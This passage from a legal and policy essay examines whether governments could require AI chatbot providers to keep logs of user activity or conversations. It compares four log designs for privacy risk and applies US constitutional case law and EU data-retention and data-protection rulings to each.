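There is less evidence about chatbots themselves. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people answer personal health questions from an animated interviewer. Some believed a person was controlling it, and others believed it was automatic. The second group was less afraid of disclosing things and showed sadness more openly. A compulsory content log would make it possible for a person to read any conversation, though this would happen later and be much less likely than the live observation the first group imagined.

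The preservation order was a rough test of how the public reacts, and ChatGPT use grew quickly while the order was in force. OpenAI reported about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 and about 800 million that October. Many users had probably never heard of the order, and growth in the total can't show whether those who had heard of it stopped asking about their health, debts or marriages. A researcher could find out by telling randomly chosen users that the service would keep their conversations for six months, then comparing the subjects they raised with those raised by everyone else.

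### What each design would reveal

The loss of privacy depends mostly on what the log contains. The table compares the four designs described earlier, from a bare event log (A) to a full content log (D), for three people who might get hold of the log.

| Design | A thief who steals the log | A litigant with a court order | A police officer who has an account name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: events | Who uses the service, when and how often | Patterns of use, but no words | When the suspect was active |
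| B: events and a hash of each output | The same, plus whether an account produced a file the thief already has | Whether the service produced an exact copy of a document | Whether the suspect's account produced a file found elsewhere |
| C: events and flagged content | The conversations that software found most alarming | An unrepresentative selection of conversations | Anything the suspect wrote that software flagged |
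| D: events and all content | Everything that users typed | A sample of everyone's conversations, as in the Times case | The suspect's whole history for the period |

Design A can still expose private information. On a general chatbot, an entry shows only that someone used it at 3 a.m., but on a service that advises people about addiction or abortion, the same entry also reveals the subject.

Design C collects the material that would hurt people most if it leaked. The earlier storage estimate assumed that a service handles 3 billion exchanges a day and that software flags one in 100. At that rate, the company would hold about 5.5 billion flagged exchanges after six months. Most would be false alarms, including novelists' murder scenes and frightened people's questions about their symptoms. They would be more useful to a blackmailer than a random sample of the same size.

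The designs that protect users also deprive other people of evidence. Under design A or B, the publishers could not have measured how often ChatGPT repeated their articles, because a hash cannot reveal a copied paragraph inside a longer answer. A person harmed by a chatbot's advice would also lack evidence unless she had kept a copy of the conversation.

### What a legal minimum would change

Supporters of logging can reply that providers already keep most of this information. That is true for many users, and OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations when the publishers asked for records. Companies also share conversations more widely than some users expect. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review chats without users' consent. In another privacy case, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff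 had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

A six-month minimum for keeping content would barely affect people who never delete anything, but it would matter to those who have chosen shorter retention. A deleted ChatGPT conversation would last about six times as long as it does now, and a Gemini conversation with activity saving turned off about 60 times as long. Businesses with zero-retention contracts would lose the main thing they bargained for.

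Deletion rights would weaken as well. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their data, but not where EU or member-state law requires the company to keep it. A content log required by such a law would therefore block erasure until the retention period ended. A US court order is not EU or member-state law, which may help explain why the October 2025 agreement released European users' data from preservation.

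A minimum retention period would also give courts more conversations to order companies to produce. Stein gave weight to two points: users had shared their words voluntarily, and OpenAI stored them in the normal course of its business. If the law forbade deletion, however, a user who wanted a conversation gone would have a stronger argument against the first point.

Mandatory content logs would most affect services that keep no readable record of conversations. Proton, a Swiss company, says its chatbot Lumo keeps no logs of conversations and stores saved chats in a form Proton cannot read. Apple says the servers handling its larger AI requests delete the data after answering, and that its staff cannot see it. Requiring a content log would make both designs illegal. Exempting them would protect their users but also give anyone avoiding the log an obvious alternative.

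An event log would leave most of these choices intact. Lumo could record that an account had sent a request without keeping the request, although even that would break a promise to keep no logs. Legislators could also set a maximum retention period, since the older compulsory records mostly have only a minimum. A law could require companies to keep event records for six months and forbid them to keep content longer than that unless the user agreed. People could still keep old chats to reread, and a thief or a litigant would find less of everyone else's content.

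## Legal limits on compelled records

The law limits what legislators can require a log to contain and who they can allow to read it. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits how officials inspect a company's records, and the First Amendment limits duties that burden speech. EU judges have gone further and struck down a law because it made companies create the records in the first place.

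### The hotel register

Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests and show the register to any police officer who asked. Officers could arrest an owner who refused, and the owner then faced up to six months in jail. A group of motel owners sued, and in June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*.

Hotels still had to keep the register. Justice Sotomayor objected that an owner could not question a demand to inspect it without risking arrest. She held that a business must have a chance to contest an inspection before a neutral decision-maker, unless the owner consents or there is an emergency.

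Little explains in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the procedure can be simple. An official issues an administrative subpoena, a written demand that requires no evidence against the particular business, and an administrative law judge hears any objection. If an officer reasonably suspects that the owner will tamper with the register, the officer can guard it until the hearing. The city attorney told the Los Angeles Times, in *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015), that the ruling upheld "the lion's share" of the law. But the police lost a deterrent, since the city had wanted hotels to know that officers could check at any time, as Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) points out.

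The Court has relaxed this rule for four closely regulated industries: liquor, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. That is why ATF investigators can inspect a gun shop unannounced. Justice Sotomayor thought that hotels, unlike those businesses, did not pose a clear and significant risk to the public. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that cheap motels had served as prisons for migrants and meeting places for the sexual exploitation of children.

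*Patel* protects the hotel but not the guests whose names are in the register. Customers generally have a weak claim when a company hands over its own records about them. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of phone-location records, even though the phone company holds them. A chatbot user could argue that a year of conversations reveals at least as much.

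Officials can also require a business to send them information without inspecting anything. A federal court in California upheld a Los Angeles rental-registration ordinance partly because it did not call for inspections, according to *C.D.Cal.: LA ordinance on providing hotel rental info valid under Patel*. A law requiring AI companies to file regular reports might therefore avoid the *Patel* problem, but officials would hold more data about people they had no reason to suspect.

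### Warrants for the performers' files

A month before *Patel*, Smith and his colleagues on the Third Circuit had ruled that inspectors needed a warrant to search the Section 2257 files of the producers who had sued. The government argued that adult film was a closely regulated industry. Smith disagreed, because anyone can start making adult films without a licence or registration. Even in a closely regulated industry, officials can skip the warrant only if requiring one would undermine enforcement. A warrant requirement was unlikely to do that here, because a producer could hardly forge a cross-referenced archive overnight, whereas a gun dealer who expects a visit can hide an illegal gun.

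The court withdrew that opinion in September 2015 to consider *Patel* and a new Supreme Court ruling on speech. In the replacement, issued in June 2016, Smith struck down the inspection provisions themselves, not just their use against the plaintiffs.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2016) told Congress that it would not take the case to the Supreme Court at that stage. It did not expect administrative warrants to hamper inspections. It was also preparing new rules, though the old ones have not been repealed.

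The Free Speech Coalition probably overstates producers' protection when it tells them that the FBI now needs probable cause to believe they have broken the law. Smith's 2015 opinion discussed administrative warrants, which a judge can approve without evidence against a particular business if inspectors chose it under a neutral plan.

Most AI companies would probably count as ordinary businesses under these rulings. The government could reply that the Supreme Court has indicated officials may inspect some new industries, such as nuclear power, without a warrant despite their short history of regulation, and that AI is also an emerging industry. It would also have a better argument for surprise inspections than it had with film producers, because a company can alter a log quickly. Hashes deposited with an outsider would weaken that argument. An official could also order the company to preserve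 the log, much as an officer can guard a hotel register until the hearing.

### Section 2257 and free speech

The First Amendment question is whether the government can require the record at all. US judges apply one of two main tests to laws that burden speech. A content-neutral law, which applies regardless of what the speech is about, faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve a substantial government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A content-based law faces strict scrutiny and must serve a compelling government interest by the least restrictive means that would work.

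The Third Circuit first treated Section 2257 as content-neutral, reasoning in 2012 that Congress had wanted to protect children, not to suppress a message. In 2015 Judge Smith upheld the record-keeping duty on that basis. He acknowledged that checking the age of a 60-year-old performer did nothing for children, but he thought the extra work was minor once a producer had a filing system. The Sinclair Institute, a large producer of sex-education films, spent $75,000 a year on compliance and earned millions.

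Then the Supreme Court decided *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, which concerned a town that restricted some kinds of outdoor signs more than others. The Court held that a law that distinguishes speech by subject is content-based, even if its purpose is innocent. Section 2257 applies only to sexually explicit images, so Smith concluded in 2016 that the law was subject to strict scrutiny.

The government argued that judges should treat the law like zoning rules for adult cinemas, which face an easier test because they target crime and decline in the surrounding streets. Smith and one colleague refused to extend that exception beyond physical premises. Judge Rendell dissented and would have kept intermediate scrutiny. The majority sent the case back to the trial judge, who then reached his 2018 compromise on age checks and records.

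Both sides appealed, and the Third Circuit replaced that compromise in September 2020. Judge Chagares, writing for the court, focused on the government's concession that nobody could reasonably mistake a clearly visible performer aged 30 or over for a child. At the six producers with figures on record, 40 to 76 per cent of performers were at least 30. A rule limited to younger performers would have protected children just as well, so the government could not enforce the age checks, the records or the labels against the ten individual plaintiffs.

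The appeals court refused to strike down the whole law because the plaintiffs had not shown that its invalid uses were substantial compared with its valid ones. The government's expert had found nearly 18 million pages with words suggesting youth on three leading pornography sites, about a third of all their pages. The trial judge had barred enforcement against every producer in the country, but the appeals court ordered him to limit that protection to the ten plaintiffs.

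The U.S. Department of Justice (2021) told Congress that it would not appeal. The plaintiffs were artists, educators, a journalist and one company making sex-education materials. The statutes "remain in force in almost all settings". The Free Speech Coalition declared victory and predicted that prosecutors would find it much harder to win a case. Its argument is strongest for producers who mostly film older performers and weakest for ordinary commercial studios.

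The government lost to the ten plaintiffs because it had demanded records about many people who had no connection with the harm, not because the judges found compulsory records wrong in themselves. A lawmaker drafting an AI log requirement would have to justify far more entries about such people.

### Checking ages without keeping a record

In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled six to three. Justice Thomas reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from children includes the power to require proof of age, so the burden on adults was incidental. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the law singled out speech by its content and should have faced strict scrutiny.

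After *Paxton*, supporters of Section 2257 can argue that its burden on adult performers is also incidental to a plainly lawful ban. But the Texas law in that case forbids websites to keep visitors' identifying information after the check. The ruling gives a state more room to require a check, but it offers little guidance on whether the state can require a lasting record of who passed.

A bill now before Congress would require much more documentation. The U.S. Senate's *PROTECT Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mike Lee introduced on 23 July 2026, would add a Section 2257B covering online platforms. Before a user could post a pornographic image, the platform would have to verify that the user was an adult. It would also need an identity document from everyone in the image, along with their written consent to each sex act and, separately, to the image's distribution.

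The bill covers sites and apps that mainly carry users' content, so it could apply to ordinary social networks as well as pornography sites. It would also apply to images already online. Violations could bring up to five years in prison. The Attorney General could also fine a platform up to $10,000 per image per day for failing to verify the uploader, starting 24 hours after a warning. A platform that left one image up for 30 days after the fines began could owe $300,000. Anyone harmed by a missing consent form could sue for at least the same daily amount.

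According to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Introduces PROTECT Act to Prevent Online Child Exploitation* (2026), the bill is consistent with First Amendment case law. One provision seems to respond to the 2020 ruling by letting the consent form omit the statement that the performer is an adult if no reasonable person could think the performer was under 30. But the exception removes only that statement. The form must still give the date of birth, and the platform must still obtain the identity document. The bill is also content-based, and platforms would probably raise the objection that succeeded against Section 2257.

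Its supporters can justify requiring records for older people more easily than Congress could when the concern was age, because someone can film a 50-year-old or publish images of her without her consent. The Office of Senator Mike Lee argues that the trauma grows each time someone views or shares such an image. A court would still ask whether prompt removal on request would work nearly as well.

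The Protect Act (S 5129) sets no retention period and has no inspection clause, though a platform would need to keep the forms to defend itself. Platforms must also block re-uploads of images they have removed, which would probably mean storing a hash of each one. The bill does not mention AI, but its wording seems to cover a fake sexual image of a recognisable person, so a platform would need that person's consent before letting a user post it. The Senate was considering the bill in late July, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Protect Act US S 5129* (2026).

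### Europe's rulings on phone records

The leading EU cases concern telephone and internet records. A 2006 directive required phone and internet companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, and to keep the data for between six months and two years. It did not cover the content of messages. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down.

The judges held that keeping the data interfered with people's privacy even if no official ever looked at it. The directive covered almost everyone, including people with no link to crime, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access. Together, the records could reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships.

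Several governments kept similar national laws, and later cases set out what those laws could require. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court rejected blanket retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed some narrower forms of retention.

| Data | When a government can require companies to keep it |
|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | During a serious, genuine threat to national security, for a limited time and subject to review |
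| Traffic and location data for selected groups or places | To fight serious crime, for a limited time |
| Data that already exists about a particular investigation | To investigate serious crime, after an order to preserve it |
| Everyone's IP addresses, which identify internet connections | To fight serious crime, for a limited time; since 2024 also lesser crime, if companies store the data so that nobody can build a detailed profile |
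| Subscribers' names and contact details | To fight crime generally |

These limits can deprive police of evidence. Irish police used retained phone data to help convict Graham Dwyer of murder. In 2022, in a case he brought, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that fighting serious crime did not justify blanket retention of such data. The Irish Supreme Court later upheld his conviction, but police in another case might not have the data.

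The European Commission began preparing a new retention law in 2025. The year before, an EU expert group had recommended that such a law cover any service able to supply electronic evidence, which is broad enough to include chatbots. The new law cannot simply override the court's judgments, because they rest on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The phone cases do not automatically apply to AI logs. Most of them interpret a directive on electronic communications, and a person asking a chatbot for a recipe is not communicating with another person. But *Digital Rights Ireland* rested directly on the Charter, which would also apply to an EU law on AI logs.

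### The AI Act and data protection

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act are easier to defend than blanket retention of phone records. They apply to systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit, they mostly cover how the system behaved, and an authority must give reasons before it can see a provider's logs.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies whenever a log contains personal data. Its data minimisation rule limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose, and a separate rule forbids them to keep the data longer than that purpose requires. The GDPR therefore in effect sets a maximum retention period, in addition to the AI Act's minimum of six months. The GDPR doesn't specify the maximum in days, so each company has to justify its own.

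If a woman applies for a job through an agency that uses an AI screening tool, and after four months asks the agency to delete her data, the agency can refuse to erase the log entries that the AI Act requires. But it cannot use the Act to justify keeping a second copy of her whole CV in the log if the entry only needed her application number and score. The agency might have another reason to keep the CV, such as defending itself against a discrimination claim, but then it would have to rely on that reason.

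The technical standards could ease the tension between vague logging duties and the GDPR by listing the fields a company needs to log for each type of system and recommending codes instead of names wherever investigators can match the codes to names later.

Data protection law can also support logging. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data to reach its result. A company that kept no record of the decision would struggle to explain it.

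### How the four designs would fare

The table applies both bodies of law to the designs described earlier, assuming a government required every general chatbot to adopt them. No court has ruled on such a law, so the table's conclusions are predictions.

| Design | Main difficulty in the United States | Main difficulty in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A: events | Modest, unless users must also prove their identity | The log covers everyone, so retention would have to be short and the data hard to turn into profiles |
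| B: events and a hash of each output | Officials could link an anonymous document to its author's account | As for A, with a link between a person and a particular document |
| C: events and flagged content | The law would have to define what to flag, which probably makes it content-based | Software would have to examine everyone's messages |
| D: events and all content | The log would record a vast amount of lawful speech to capture a little evidence of crime | A blanket record of content is more intrusive than the phone data the court has already protected |

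A legislator who wanted to spare most users might choose Design C and require logs only for conversations about weapons or sex. Under US law, that narrower requirement would probably face strict scrutiny because it singles out subjects, while a law that recorded every conversation might face only intermediate scrutiny. The legislator could partly avoid this problem by flagging only content that is already illegal, such as child sexual abuse material.

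The EU court's ruling in *Schrems* (2015) is the most serious obstacle to design D. The judges held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, which no public interest can justify. A government could reply that its law only made companies store the conversations, and that officials would need a judge's permission to open each one. That difference is real but might not be enough, since the court objected to phone companies storing much less.

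### Where the speech argument is strong, and where it is weak

A law requiring companies to keep every prompt would face a serious First Amendment challenge. Prompts are plainly speech, though it is less settled whether a chatbot's answers are. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive information.

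The Supreme Court has protected people from having to identify themselves in order to speak or read. In 1965 it struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist literature until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In 2002 it struck down a town's rule requiring a permit to promote a cause door to door, partly because, as Smith notes, many people support causes anonymously.

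*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) came closer to a dispute about logs. California required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The Court struck down the rule 6–3, noting that officials had hardly ever used the lists to start an investigation. The state had also accidentally published nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms. A government that wanted to require AI logs would need better evidence that officials would use them and could protect them.

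The government would have a reasonable case too. A log does not stop anyone from typing anything, companies already keep many conversations, and nobody can know in advance which one will matter to a murder inquiry. If the law covered every subject, a judge might accept Smith's reasoning from 2015 that adding entries to an existing system burdens speech only slightly. The law could also require a warrant before officials read the logs.

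But under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that less burdensome measures would fail, not just that its method is easier. It would have to explain why preservation requests, event logs and reports of dangerous conversations were not enough. At the daily rate assumed earlier, ChatGPT would have handled about 540 billion exchanges in the first half of 2026. Even if each of the 146 government requests for content in that period had sought 10,000 exchanges, together they would have covered fewer than three in every million. A full log might lead to more requests, but the government would struggle to justify requiring the rest to be kept.

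A service might also win an exemption without overturning the law, as the ten plaintiffs did. A chatbot for abuse survivors, for example, could bring evidence that its users would leave if it stored what they wrote. That would be more persuasive than a general claim that users are afraid.

Utah's law on AI-generated intimate images, which requires a record of consent, falls somewhere in between. It is content-based, like Section 2257, but it requires records only about recognisable people whose images someone wants to fake, so every record concerns a person the harm could affect. Utah could still have to show why the records must be kept for seven years.

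The speech argument against mandatory logs is weakest for institutions that make decisions about people. A bank's log of how its software scored a loan application is a business record, like its payroll or accounts, and keeping it does not stop the bank or the applicant from expressing an opinion. The bank does not need anonymity, and the applicant may need the log to challenge a refusal. A police force required to keep the first AI draft of a report has an even weaker objection, since it is part of the state. Applicants and suspects still have privacy interests, which the law can protect by limiting what the log contains and who sees it.

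Even so, a high-risk label does not remove every speech problem. The EU's AI Act also classes as high-risk some systems meant to influence how people vote, so a party that uses one could have to log its use. If a US state copied that rule, it would make political campaigns keep records of how they tried to persuade voters, and judges would probably examine that requirement far more sceptically than a rule for banks.
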